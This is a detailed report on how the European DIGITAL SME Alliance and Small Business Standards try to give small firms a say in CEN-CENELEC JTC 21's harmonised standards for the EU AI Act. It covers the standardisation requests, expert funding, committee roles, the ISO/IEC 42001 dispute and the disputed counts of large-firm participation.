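# The European DIGITAL SME Alliance and small firms' part in writing the AI Act's standards

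## Why do the AI Act's technical standards matter to small firms, and who speaks for those firms?

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance is a Brussels association that represents small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in information technology. The EU defines an SME as an enterprise with fewer than 250 staff that also stays under set financial limits. Among other things, the Alliance tries to get these firms a say in the technical standards that support the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. The Act places broadly worded duties on companies that sell AI systems for sensitive uses, and leaves most of the detail to standards written by private bodies.

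### The Alliance

Most of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's members are themselves associations. The Alliance's *About us* page lists 30 national and regional SME associations, from EU member states and neighbouring countries, and more than 45,000 companies. The company total is the Alliance's own figure. Membership is open to SME associations, clusters and innovation hubs, according to the Alliance's *Associations membership* page, so a software company that joins its national association presumably adds one to the total even if it has no direct contact with the Alliance. An entry on an EU website, the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, lists the same 30 associations but only around 20,000 firms, though it may be out of date. Both totals measure how many firms the member associations reach, and are little guide to how many take part in the Alliance's work.

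The Alliance has a board, a secretariat and working groups, including one on standards. Individual companies can join a separate service, the European Digital Innovators Club, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Become a DIGITAL SME Member* page reserves material on board activities for full members. Signumi's *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, a commercial company profile, gives the founding date as 13 August 2008 and the legal form as international non-profit association. It also lists a gross margin (roughly, income less bought-in goods and services) of about €1.39 million for 2024, up from about €780,000 in 2022. These figures don't show how much comes from membership fees and how much from grants, but EU-funded projects come first in the Alliance's own list of its activities.

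### From a legal requirement to a cited standard

The AI Act treats recruitment software as a high-risk system, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. A twelve-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants must therefore set up, document and maintain a risk management system under Article 9. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024), the firm must identify known and foreseeable risks, take measures to remove or reduce them, and bring whatever remains down to a "reasonable" level. Article 9 doesn't specify how many tests this takes, what data to use for them, or how small the remaining risk must be.

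Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" into product law and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission asks for in support of a particular law. For the AI Act, the Commission sent a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private-law organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. They were free to refuse the request but accepted it. On risk management, the Commission told them to cover every element of Article 9, to treat risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and to describe a process that runs through the whole life of the system.

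JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. One of its working groups produced prEN 18228, a draft standard on risk management. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* summarises the steps: the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. The provider must also set objective criteria for the risks it will accept. The draft therefore turns one phrase in the law into several tasks for the twelve-person firm. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and advise on the law, but they don't write the standards.

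The next stage is the public enquiry. The draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out to the national bodies in May 2026, and each of them consults in its own country. In Finland, SFS invited comments from 10 May to 9 July (*Ehdotuksen tiedot*, 2026); in Germany, DIN (2026) took them from 11 September to 11 November. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, points out that anyone in a member country may comment, even without belonging to the national body.

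Normally, the national bodies then hold a formal vote on the final text. But in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards, which let a draft skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. For a draft that takes this route, the enquiry is the national bodies' last vote, so small firms have good reason to take part in it.

The European Commission checks the finished standard against the law and the original request. It described its checklist in a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. Among other things, a standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

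If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. This step, known as citation, gives the standard its legal effect. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An annex to each standard shows which clause covers which article. The Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof. An inspector who doubts the recruitment firm's risk management has to show what is wrong with it. A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally after citation, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference.

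The first AI Act standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the stage record on CEN's page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Enquiry to citation took a little under a year. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be cited around May 2027.

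### Why a voluntary standard is hard to do without

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the recruitment firm could follow another specification or write its own. It would then have to decide what counts as a thorough search for hazards, justify its criteria for acceptable risk, and show how its approach complies with Article 9. A large company has lawyers and test engineers for this work, but a firm without a compliance department would have to pay outside experts or take people off the product. It would still lack the presumption of conformity.

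Gornet and Maxwell note that providers of certain high-risk systems can avoid an assessment by an outside body only if they apply harmonised standards. They conclude that using the standards is "quasi obligatory" for companies that want to stay competitive, and they cite the 2012 *Fra.bo* case, about product certification in Germany, as a sign that a voluntary standard can be binding in practice.

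This prediction seems right, but the support for it comes from older kinds of product. No provider has yet had to make the choice for a high-risk AI system under the Act, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

If the rules start to apply before a standard exists, a firm has the same duties but must take the harder route of showing compliance without one. Following an international standard may help, but it doesn't necessarily bring a presumption of conformity. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, and judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. A small company that has already paid for ISO/IEC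 42001 certification therefore can't rely on it to meet that requirement. The Commission can fill a gap with guidance or with its own "common specifications" under Article 41. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

A standard can also hurt the firms it is supposed to help. If the risk management standard called for tests that only a company with huge datasets could run, the twelve-person firm could not take the easy route. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance raised this worry early, in its *AI Standardisation Request* statement. The European Ombudsman observed that CEN and CENELEC, which draft the standards, must make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. Small firms therefore have a stake in who takes part in the drafting.

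### The two standardisation requests

The Commission has issued its standardisation request twice. It adopted the first version, *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), while Parliament and Council were still negotiating the AI Act. After the Act became law, the Commission replaced that version with *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), partly to match the final text and partly because CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. Both versions cover the same ten subjects: risk management, data governance and quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The article numbers changed between versions and are easy to mix up.

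| | 2023 request, C(2023)3215 | 2025 request, C(2025)3871 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the standards | 30 April 2025 (Art. 1) | 31 August 2025 (Art. 1) |
| Progress reports to the Commission | Every six months (Art. 3(1)) | Every three months (Art. 3(1)) |
| Duty to report on SME participation | Art. 3(5)(a) | Art. 3(4)(a) |
| Work programme must list steps to involve SMEs | Art. 2(1)(a) | No separate clause |
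| Expiry | 28 February 2026 (Art. 4) | 28 February 2027 (Art. 5) |

Even the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman mistakenly combines the article number from 2025 with the six-month interval from 2023. The new deadline was hardly realistic, because it fell ten weeks after the decision and CEN and CENELEC had two months of that time just to update their work programme.

The second annex to the 2025 request contains what may be the most useful sentence for small firms. It requires CEN and CENELEC to draft standards that reflect "appropriate consideration of the specificities and costs" of SMEs, above all on quality management and conformity assessment. Unlike the reporting duty, which concerns who took part, this requirement applies to the content of the standards. It could have some force, because the Commission must compare each finished standard with its request before citing it. But "appropriate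 consideration" is open to interpretation, and the Commission seems very unlikely to reject a badly overdue standard on that ground alone.

### What the law obliges anyone to do

Both requests rest on *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the EU's general law on standardisation. Article 5 requires European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC to encourage and facilitate the "appropriate representation and effective participation" of all stakeholders, including SMEs. Article 6 requires national standards bodies to make it easier for SMEs to obtain standards and take part in writing them, for instance through special rates or free access to drafts. Article 40 of the AI Act adds that those involved in standardisation should seek a balanced representation of interests, in line with these provisions.

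These are duties to make an effort and report on it. Nobody has to reserve a seat for a small firm, give it a vote or accept its amendment. The reporting is also partly self-assessment, since CEN compiled much of its 2025 report on the Regulation from an online survey of its own members, the national standards bodies. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it must ensure that standards are developed through a procedure that respects EU law, so in principle a committee that shut out small firms could have trouble getting its standard cited. But the checklist items the Commission singled out all concern the text of a standard, not who wrote it.

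The provisions may change soon. In a notice for a June 2026 event, Small Business Standards described the Regulation as under revision and said it expected a Commission proposal that autumn.

### Small Business Standards and the Alliance

Small Business Standards (SBS) has the legal mandate to speak for small firms in standardisation. Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012 entitles SMEs, consumers, the environment and workers each to a European representative, and SBS fills that role for SMEs. It is a non-profit association, part-funded by the EU. It covers every trade, so its calendar includes forums on lifts and protective clothing as well as webinars on digital technology.

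The Alliance is a founding member of SBS and runs its information technology work, which the Alliance's *SME Representation* page calls the "ICT sectoral approach". It represents SBS on the Multi-Stakeholder Platform on ICT Standardisation, which advises the Commission. In its own name, the Alliance has belonged to the Commission's High-Level Forum on European Standardisation since January 2023 and has been a non-voting liaison organisation to JTC 21 since July 2023.

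The individual experts who sit in the committees are separate from both SBS and the Alliance. SBS recruits them through a yearly open call and appoints them to represent SMEs, while the Alliance's page presents those in its field, including one or more in JTC 21, as "our ICT standardisation SME experts". Both descriptions can be true of the same person, but readers can easily credit the Alliance with a seat that belongs to SBS, or mistake an Alliance position paper for the expert's view.

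## How do small firms' experts get into the committee, and what can they do there?

An expert from a small firm can reach JTC 21 through a national standards body, through SBS, or through a liaison organisation such as the Alliance. All three routes allow the expert to join the working groups, where experts draft the standards. Only the national bodies vote, so an expert who joins through SBS or the Alliance has to persuade them.

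| Route | Who pays | Access | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards body | The firm, unless the expert has a grant | Working groups; a say in the mirror committee | One per country |
| SBS | SBS, with an outside co-funder | Working groups; observer's seat in JTC 21; formal opinions on drafts | None |
| Liaison organisation | The organisation or the expert's firm, unless there is a grant | Working groups; observer's seat in JTC 21; right to propose texts | None |

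### Joining through a national body

Each national body can send up to three delegates to JTC 21 to present their country's position, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Understanding the CEN Standardization process* (2026), a training course for committee officers. CEN asks members of the working groups instead to act in a personal capacity and give their best advice, although they also declare who employs and sponsors them.

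An engineer from the twelve-person recruitment software firm could therefore join a working group through the national body, propose new wording for a clause, and then argue in that body's mirror committee about how the country should vote on the result. Neither SBS nor the Alliance can offer both a part in the drafting and a say in a country's vote.

The cost of taking part depends on the country. Luxembourg charges nothing, and its standards body, ILNAS, counted 23 national delegates on AI in November 2025 (*AI Act and Standardization*, 2025). Even there, the firm loses the hours its engineer spends on meetings and drafts.

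### The SBS expert scheme

Small Business Standards (SBS) pays experts to do this work on behalf of all small firms. Its *Open call for experts to represent SMEs in standardisation work* (2026), which closed on 18 September, sets the terms for 2027. Candidates need technical knowledge, a background in small firms, good English and a letter of support from a recognised SME association. They name a committee and at least one working group, and explain why it matters to SMEs. A selection committee assesses the applications and the SBS board approves the final list. Appointments last a year and SBS can renew them.

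Experts receive a lump sum of €10,500 a year, however many committees they follow, plus fixed amounts for approved trips. At a day rate of €500, the lump sum would cover 21 days, which isn't much for work on AI standards. In late 2025, for example, the working group on risk management was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider comments on a single draft, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

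According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Open Call for ICT Experts to represent SMEs in Standardisation Groups*, experts must find outside co-funding, which their employers can no longer provide. The Alliance offers to cover the co-funding for the most strategic groups, but for now only for members of its Innovators Club, including firms that join during the application period. So although SBS makes the appointments, the Alliance has some influence over who can afford to apply. Experts may also ask SBS for an unpaid appointment, with the same reporting duties.

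Those duties are fairly heavy. Each expert writes an action plan and two activity reports a year, and runs SBS's SME Compatibility Test, an online questionnaire, on drafts. SBS also expects its experts to represent European SMEs as a whole, not their own company or country. This is slightly at odds with CEN's rule that working group members act in a personal capacity, though an expert who sincerely thinks a clause is too expensive for small firms can satisfy both.

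The scheme has stayed about the same size since 2022, when SBS appointed 67 experts, according to Small Business Standards' *Experts Activities Report 2022* (2024). A presentation by Olabarria, the secretary general of SBS, lists 71 experts and 88 applications for 2023, so most applicants seem to get in. The scheme had 68 experts in 2024 and 75 in 2025, and SBS expects to fund about 70 in 2027. The 2025 experts together covered 290 committees and working groups, almost four each.

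Three of Small Business Standards' 2025 digital experts worked in JTC 21, according to its *Digital Society* list. Emilia Tantar followed Working Groups 1 and 2, Yih Liang Tan followed Working Group 3 on engineering, and Sandra Feliciano followed Working Groups 2 and 4. None of them covered Working Group 5, on cybersecurity. An undated list on the organisation's *Digitalisation* page shows only Tantar in JTC 21, so the team has probably grown.

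The European Commission told the Ombudsman that SBS received an average of €1.65 million a year in EU action grants, which covers all of its subjects and activities. The EU agency EISMEA runs the call for this grant, and its *Support to organisations representing small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and societal stakeholders* explains that only SBS can apply. At the 2027 rate, three AI experts would cost €31,500 a year in lump sums, about 2% of the average grant.

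### What SBS reports about AI

Small Business Standards (SBS) gives little detail in its accounts of its AI work. In its *Experts Activities Report 2024*, Tantar describes bringing "SME feedback, contributions and challenges" to CEN/CLC/TR 17894, a technical report on conformity assessment, which means checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. Tantar edited the document, so probably did influence it. But SBS doesn't identify any passage that changed to benefit small firms, and a technical report is informative and can't give a presumption of conformity.

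Small Business Standards' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists no AI standard among its key technical achievements. The entries from other trades are specific. In the revision of a standard for escape breathing apparatus, for instance, SBS credits its written comments with changes to the technical requirements and test parameters. A comparable entry for AI would name a draft, the comment and the new wording.

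The Compatibility Test could supply some of this evidence. Since 2023, SBS experts have had to run it on every enquiry draft they follow. Its 21 questions cover matters such as clarity and compliance costs. In 2024, 53 of the 64 completed tests produced a "good" rating for SMEs and none produced a "poor" one, which suggests that the test was lenient. In December 2025, SBS introduced stricter scoring and a way to flag a critical flaw in an otherwise acceptable standard. Neither report gives a score for an AI draft.

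SBS experts are also supposed to agree on the small firms' position among themselves and with SBS's member associations. For digital subjects, this happens in SBS's Digitalisation Working Group, which met twice in 2025. Its topics included AI sandboxes (supervised test environments for new systems), the Cyber Resilience Act, the Data Act, digital twins and eHealth. Two meetings can't have left much time to discuss individual clauses of a draft AI standard.

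SBS has also had the right of opinion since 2 September 2024, which the other Annex III organisations have had since 2017, according to CEN's *Effective participation of Annex III Organizations in Standardization*. SBS can declare itself for or against a draft at the enquiry and again at the formal vote. The national bodies can see the opinion while they vote, but it doesn't count towards the result, as CEN and CENELEC (2026) told committee officers, so a national body can ignore an unfavourable one.

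### The Alliance as a liaison organisation

JTC 21 admitted the Alliance as a liaison organisation in July 2023, two months after the Commission's first standardisation request. To apply for this status, an organisation sends a form to the joint management centre of CEN and CENELEC, whose staff first assess the application. The committee's national members then vote on it over four weeks. If they approve it, the organisation signs an agreement and appoints its representatives.

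Its liaison agreement lets the European DIGITAL SME Alliance attend meetings, read all the working documents, and propose technical texts that might later become standards, according to the Alliance's *DIGITAL SME signs a liaison agreement with CEN-CENELEC's JTC21 on Artificial Intelligence*. The right of opinion belongs to Annex III organisations, so the Alliance would have to ask SBS to exercise it.

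SBS already represented small firms on the committee, so the liaison seat mainly lets the Alliance see the drafts itself and make proposals that SBS's other member associations haven't agreed to. In its announcement, the Alliance asked its members to send in points of contention, but confidentiality limits what it can show them. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, which the European Commission quotes in its reply, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. The Alliance can describe a problem to its members, but it can't simply send a draft to thousands of companies for comment.

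The European DIGITAL SME Alliance also says its presence supports its "already engaged experts" in the committee. It doesn't name any text it has proposed itself, so the agreement shows that it has access but doesn't yet show that it has influence.

### Who runs Working Group 2?

Working Group 2, on "operational aspects", drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. These standards affect nearly everything the recruitment firm would have to do. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that SBS "holds the convenorship" of this group, wording that makes it sound as if the post belonged to SBS.

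The post of convenor formally belongs to a person. Under CEN's published rules, JTC 21's members nominate a convenor, and the committee appoints that person for up to six years. It can then extend the term by up to three years at a time. The members are the national bodies, so SBS can't nominate anyone in its own name.

Emilia Tantar became convenor in June 2021, when JTC 21 was founded, and was still convenor according to SBS's report on 2024. *A journey in standardisation from an SME R&D lens*, a set of slides by Tantar (2023), describes work at Black Swan LUX, a small AI company spun off from the University of Luxembourg. Tantar also led Luxembourg's delegation and its national AI committee at the time. The slides list Luxembourg's free participation and a StandICT.eu grant as sources of support, but not SBS. This suggests that the nomination came through Luxembourg, and that "SBS holds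 the convenorship" means only that the convenor is an SBS expert.

The Alliance joined JTC 21 two years after the appointment, so it had no formal part in making it. The Alliance may have given informal support, but it doesn't claim to have done so on its page about SME representation. The unnamed AI expert on that page is probably Tantar, whom SBS lists in the same committees.

The convenor calls and chairs the meetings, keeps the work moving and reports to JTC 21. The convenor's most important power is probably to judge whether a draft is ready for public enquiry, including whether its technical content is good enough and whether the group has reached consensus. A convenor who cares about small firms can make sure someone asks what a test would cost, and can set aside meeting time to discuss the answer.

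The *CEN-CENELEC Internal Regulations* (2026) require "strict impartiality" of a committee's chair. CEN's description of the convenor's role has no equivalent requirement, but a convenor who has to judge consensus fairly can't also campaign for one side. This may be why SBS has Feliciano in Working Group 2 as well, although it doesn't normally appoint two experts to the same group.

In its current call, SBS warns that a place in a national delegation may be incompatible with an SBS appointment to the same committee. The 2023 slides by Tantar, the convenor, don't mention SBS, so the two roles may never have overlapped. StandICT.eu's *Progress and lead deliver to enquiry of EN AI Conformity assessment*, a page about a later project Tantar undertook as convenor, lists Tantar's organisation as the Luxembourg House of Cybersecurity, not Black Swan LUX. According to the project description, a single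 conformity assessment standard will reduce small firms' costs and legal uncertainty, though this is only a forecast.

ETUC reported that Working Group 2's draft on quality management was the first of the requested standards to go to public enquiry. The group also planned to start a catalogue of AI risks in 2026, using material it had set aside so that it could finish the risk management draft sooner. A small firm with no risk specialist could use the catalogue as a starting point when looking for hazards.

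### The Inclusiveness task group

In January 2023, JTC 21 created a task group on inclusiveness on the joint initiative of SBS and ETUC. The group began in Working Group 2 and later moved to Working Group 1, which advises the whole committee on strategy. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and a representative of the consumer organisation ANEC has since become co-chair. It meets monthly. The European Commission lists SBS, some civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and Commission staff as active participants.

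The group's most visible product is its newsletter, which by December 2025 had reached its twelfth edition and had about 500 subscribers. It's probably the most useful free guide to the committee's work for a small firm. ETUC and the other contributors list each draft with its stage and any closing date for comments. The December 2025 issue, for example, gave 22 January 2026 as the deadline for comments on the quality management draft. The newsletter can't reproduce the drafts, which are confidential until the enquiry.

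The task group also surveyed JTC 21's participants in 2025 and proposed measures to make the work more inclusive. Those measures are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders can't check whether anyone has carried them out.

### The Alliance's own programmes

The Alliance has a Working Group Standards, which covers all of information technology, and a Focus Group AI, where members can discuss the Act. Massimo Vanetti, who has chaired the Working Group Standards, is also an SBS expert and was vice-chair of the general assembly of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, until the end of 2024. People like Vanetti and Tantar carry information between the organisations, but they also make it hard to say which organisation achieved what.

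The Alliance is a partner in StandICT.eu 2026, an EU-funded project that pays European experts to work on standards. It leads the project's stakeholder engagement, according to 5G PPP's *Call for experts in standardisation*. Grants go up to €10,000 per expert, and the call particularly encouraged applications on the metaverse and digital product passports. Experts with a StandICT.eu grant can also receive SBS money, but only for different tasks, because SBS forbids double funding.

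The project also trains small firms. Chourreau's slides for one session include a talk on why SMEs should take part in standards work and what a convenor does. The speaker and the business cases came from fields such as blockchain and electronic invoicing, so a firm would have learned how committees work but little about the AI drafts.

To help firms comply, the Alliance and SBS developed an online assessment tool with EIT Digital, an innovation network. A firm answers a series of questions, and the tool sorts its AI system into one of four risk levels. Tantar advised on the conformity assessment part. The tool can save a firm a first visit to a lawyer, but it explains rules that others have written. Grants and training sessions may later lead to better comments on the drafts, though the number of participants wouldn't show whether they had.

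### An illustrative case: the costly test

Suppose a draft on risk management required every provider to test its system on 50,000 real cases a year, which would cost the recruitment software firm €40,000. The clause and figures are invented, but the procedure is real.

The firm might first hear of the clause in the Alliance's Focus Group AI, from someone who follows the committee. It can tell the group what the test would cost and find out whether other firms have the same problem. It can take full part in this discussion, but it probably hasn't seen the draft, and nobody in JTC 21 has to consider the outcome.

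An SBS expert or the Alliance's representative could then take the objection to Working Group 2 and propose an alternative, such as a smaller sample with a statistical justification. The firm itself takes part only if its own engineer has joined the group. Other experts may reply, perhaps rightly, that a small sample would miss rare errors. If the group keeps the test, SBS can object again in JTC 21. The national members can overrule it by majority, but they must record sustained opposition from a partner organisation such as SBS.

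The public enquiry is the firm's first chance to read the text and comment in its own name, through the national body. SBS can add an unfavourable opinion. During the twelve-week enquiry, each mirror committee settles its country's vote. If the firm belongs to the mirror committee, it can argue for a "no". Otherwise it can only send in a comment, which may not be taken up.

A national body's vote against a draft may not be enough to stop it. The draft passes if at least 55% of the votes are in favour and the countries that cast them have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. If thirty national bodies voted, the draft could pass with thirteen against, as long as the other seventeen met the population threshold.

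The next step depends on whether JTC 21 holds a formal vote. Under the ordinary rules, if the committee skips this vote, it can't make technical changes to the draft after the enquiry. If the same applies to an AI draft on the fast route, the firm can get the test removed only by using its comment to persuade the committee to hold the vote. The working group could then change the clause, and the mirror committees would vote again. After that, CEN and CENELEC correct only obvious editorial errors, so they wouldn't remove the €40,000 test.

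## Do large firms dominate the writing of AI standards?

Large firms have clear advantages in JTC 21. They can pay for more experts, join more national bodies and draw on longer experience. Whether they dominate the work is less clear, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants and the two available counts suggest different answers. Neither count shows how many participants come from small firms.

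### The criticism

The Alliance argues that standards reflect the people who write them, and that cost and lack of awareness keep small firms out. Standards can come to favour large firms without anyone acting in bad faith. An engineer from a large company may propose a test on 50,000 cases because that company already runs one. If no small firm takes part, the others may never learn that some firms can't afford the test. Grants can help with the cost of taking part, but they don't help firms that have never heard of the committee.

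Kilian, Jäck and Ebel also reported unequal participation in 2025, after interviewing 23 AI providers. Interviews can show what keeps firms away, but 23 providers are too few to show how the seats are split between large and small firms.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that investigates corporate lobbying, made a stronger accusation in January 2025. Its *Bias baked in* alleges that large technology companies deliberately use their advantages to keep the standards weak. The evidence includes interviews with more than ten people working on the standards, several of them anonymous. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, agreed on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants, but didn't accuse them of abusing the process.

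The Observatory also says that the Commission left ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, out of the AI request, reportedly because US and Chinese companies had come to dominate it. If so, the Commission chose CEN and CENELEC partly to avoid that dominance.

### How a large firm can gain influence

A company with branches in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each of them, while the twelve-person recruitment software firm can join only one. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments on behalf of one company.

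This could matter in a working group, where the convenor judges whether there is consensus. Support from seven countries looks like broad agreement, even if it comes from one employer. It could also affect the votes, because a company that sits in several mirror committees can argue for the same position in each. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that such a company would do best to send its strongest people to Germany and France. The population threshold in the voting rules makes large countries especially valuable.

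Few national bodies publish their membership, but by the Observatory's count, industry holds more than half the seats on the AI committees of France, the UK and the Netherlands. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM all have people on both the French and the British committees. About a quarter of the British committee's 89 members come from large corporations or multinationals. Since industry as a whole holds over half the seats, perhaps another quarter belong to smaller companies. This is a rough inference, but it suggests that industry's share of seats is much larger than the share held by large firms.

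Membership is also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. In a group that small, a company that can spare one engineer for most of the week would have a lot of influence.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to the Observatory. The post doesn't give Microsoft a country's vote, because a head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed. But the head has some choice over how firmly to argue and when to raise a question.

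JTC 21's February 2024 meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office, which the Observatory emphasizes, is weaker evidence of large firms' dominance. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that the national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the next meeting was at a university in Bath.

Consultants are harder to trace because they don't have to name their clients publicly, whatever they declare inside a working group. In JTC 21's meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. Some of the Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak in countries where the companies have no office. No source linked a particular consultant to a particular client, so the practice is plausible but unproven.

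A company can also gain influence by supplying the first draft. A working group often starts with no text and an open call for contributions, Shrishak said, and a company with an internal policy on AI risk can send it in. If the group builds on that policy, the company will find the finished standard easy to follow, while everyone else has to argue for changes. The recruitment software firm probably has no written policy to offer. However, the Observatory doesn't trace any clause of a draft back to a company's policy.

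Many texts also come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, where large technology companies are even more dominant, according to the Observatory's sources. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO and IEC standards. Seven of the international texts had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. A small firm that joins only the European committee may therefore arrive after others have settled much of the wording.

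There are good reasons to reuse international standards, though. A small firm that sells outside the EU would also benefit if the same standard applied everywhere.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest test of these claims is the argument over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A Microsoft employee edited it and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US technology companies pushed hard to have it adopted as the AI Act's quality management standard. A company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would then have had little extra to do.

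There were two main objections. Hallensleben pointed out that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The other objection was that ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, as the European Commission told the Observatory, while the Act is about risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Recruitment software is an example of the difference. The provider's risks include lawsuits and lost customers, while the Act addresses the risk that the software unfairly rejects applicants. If those applicants never find out why they were rejected, the provider may face little risk and could decide that the problem isn't worth fixing. The expert on both committees said that the ISO definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit.

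The European Commission gave similar reasons when it ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17, the Act's requirement on quality management. It found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the overall objective.

Relying on international texts posed another problem because ISO and IEC standards often recommend a practice without requiring it, and only requirements help give a presumption of conformity. The expert blamed the weak wording on industry lobbying, since requirements cost companies money.

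JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. This work led to EN 18286, the separate European standard that the Commission has since cited. The companies that wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged therefore lost the main argument, which counts against the idea that they control the committee.

But the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, according to the Observatory. Delays like this hurt small firms most. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted delays so that the work would stay at international level. They offered no proof, and a disagreement this basic could easily take a year to settle even if nobody was stalling.

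The outcome of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 may not be a good guide to disputes about cost. Opponents of the standard could show that it conflicted with the Act, and the Commission agreed. An expensive test may still satisfy the law, so a small firm that objects to one has little to rely on beyond the request's vague clause on SMEs' costs.

### Two counts of who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to count JTC 21's participants from the outside. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others described as involved, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages, for a total of 143 names.

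| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Remainder | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55% of the list, the figure that Euronews (2025) and others reported. More than half of the 54 company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for US corporations. They were 9% of everyone on the list, the same share as civil society. Another four people worked for Huawei. The largest foreign technology companies were therefore well short of a majority by headcount, although several of them had more than one representative and most European companies had only one.

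The count shows very little about small firms because the Observatory put companies of every size in one group. An engineer from a twelve-person firm would count as a corporate representative, just like one from Microsoft. Many consultancies are probably SMEs too. The 55% covers business as a whole, so it could rise if more small firms joined.

The Observatory's list was also incomplete. It had 143 members, but the European Commission, which could see the register, put the total at more than 200. If the total were exactly 200 and included everyone on the list, business would have between 39% and 68% of the places, depending on how many of the missing 57 worked for companies or consultancies. There could well be a bias in who mentions the committee online, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise this kind of work and civil servants don't, but the Observatory saw no reason to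 assume one.

A survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness produced a very different result. In March 2025, the group sent participants a questionnaire asking about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still in the majority, though it had no official figures then.

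The two counts may not contradict each other, since much depends on who counts as an "independent". A self-employed consultant could choose that label in the questionnaire, while the Observatory would count the same person as business. If all 24 consultants on the Observatory's list were counted as independents instead, companies would have 38% and everyone else 62%, which is close to the questionnaire's result.

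The questionnaire may also have missed people, so its respondents could differ a good deal from the committee as a whole. A trade union representative chairs the task group, and people who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer. Outsiders can't see the full results, and the Commission's summary doesn't give the number of replies.

A better count would separate small firms from large ones, but it still wouldn't show who has the most influence, because it would count someone who edits a draft the same as someone who joins one call a year. Neither the Observatory nor the task group measured who attends regularly, who writes the text or whose comments the working groups accept, and neither covered the national bodies' votes.

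### The Commission's answer and the Ombudsman's decision

The European Commission doesn't regard a large industry presence as a fault. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how to build and test AI systems, and many of them work for companies, which are also the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to include industry, but they don't explain why a few large companies should have several people taking part when most small firms have none.

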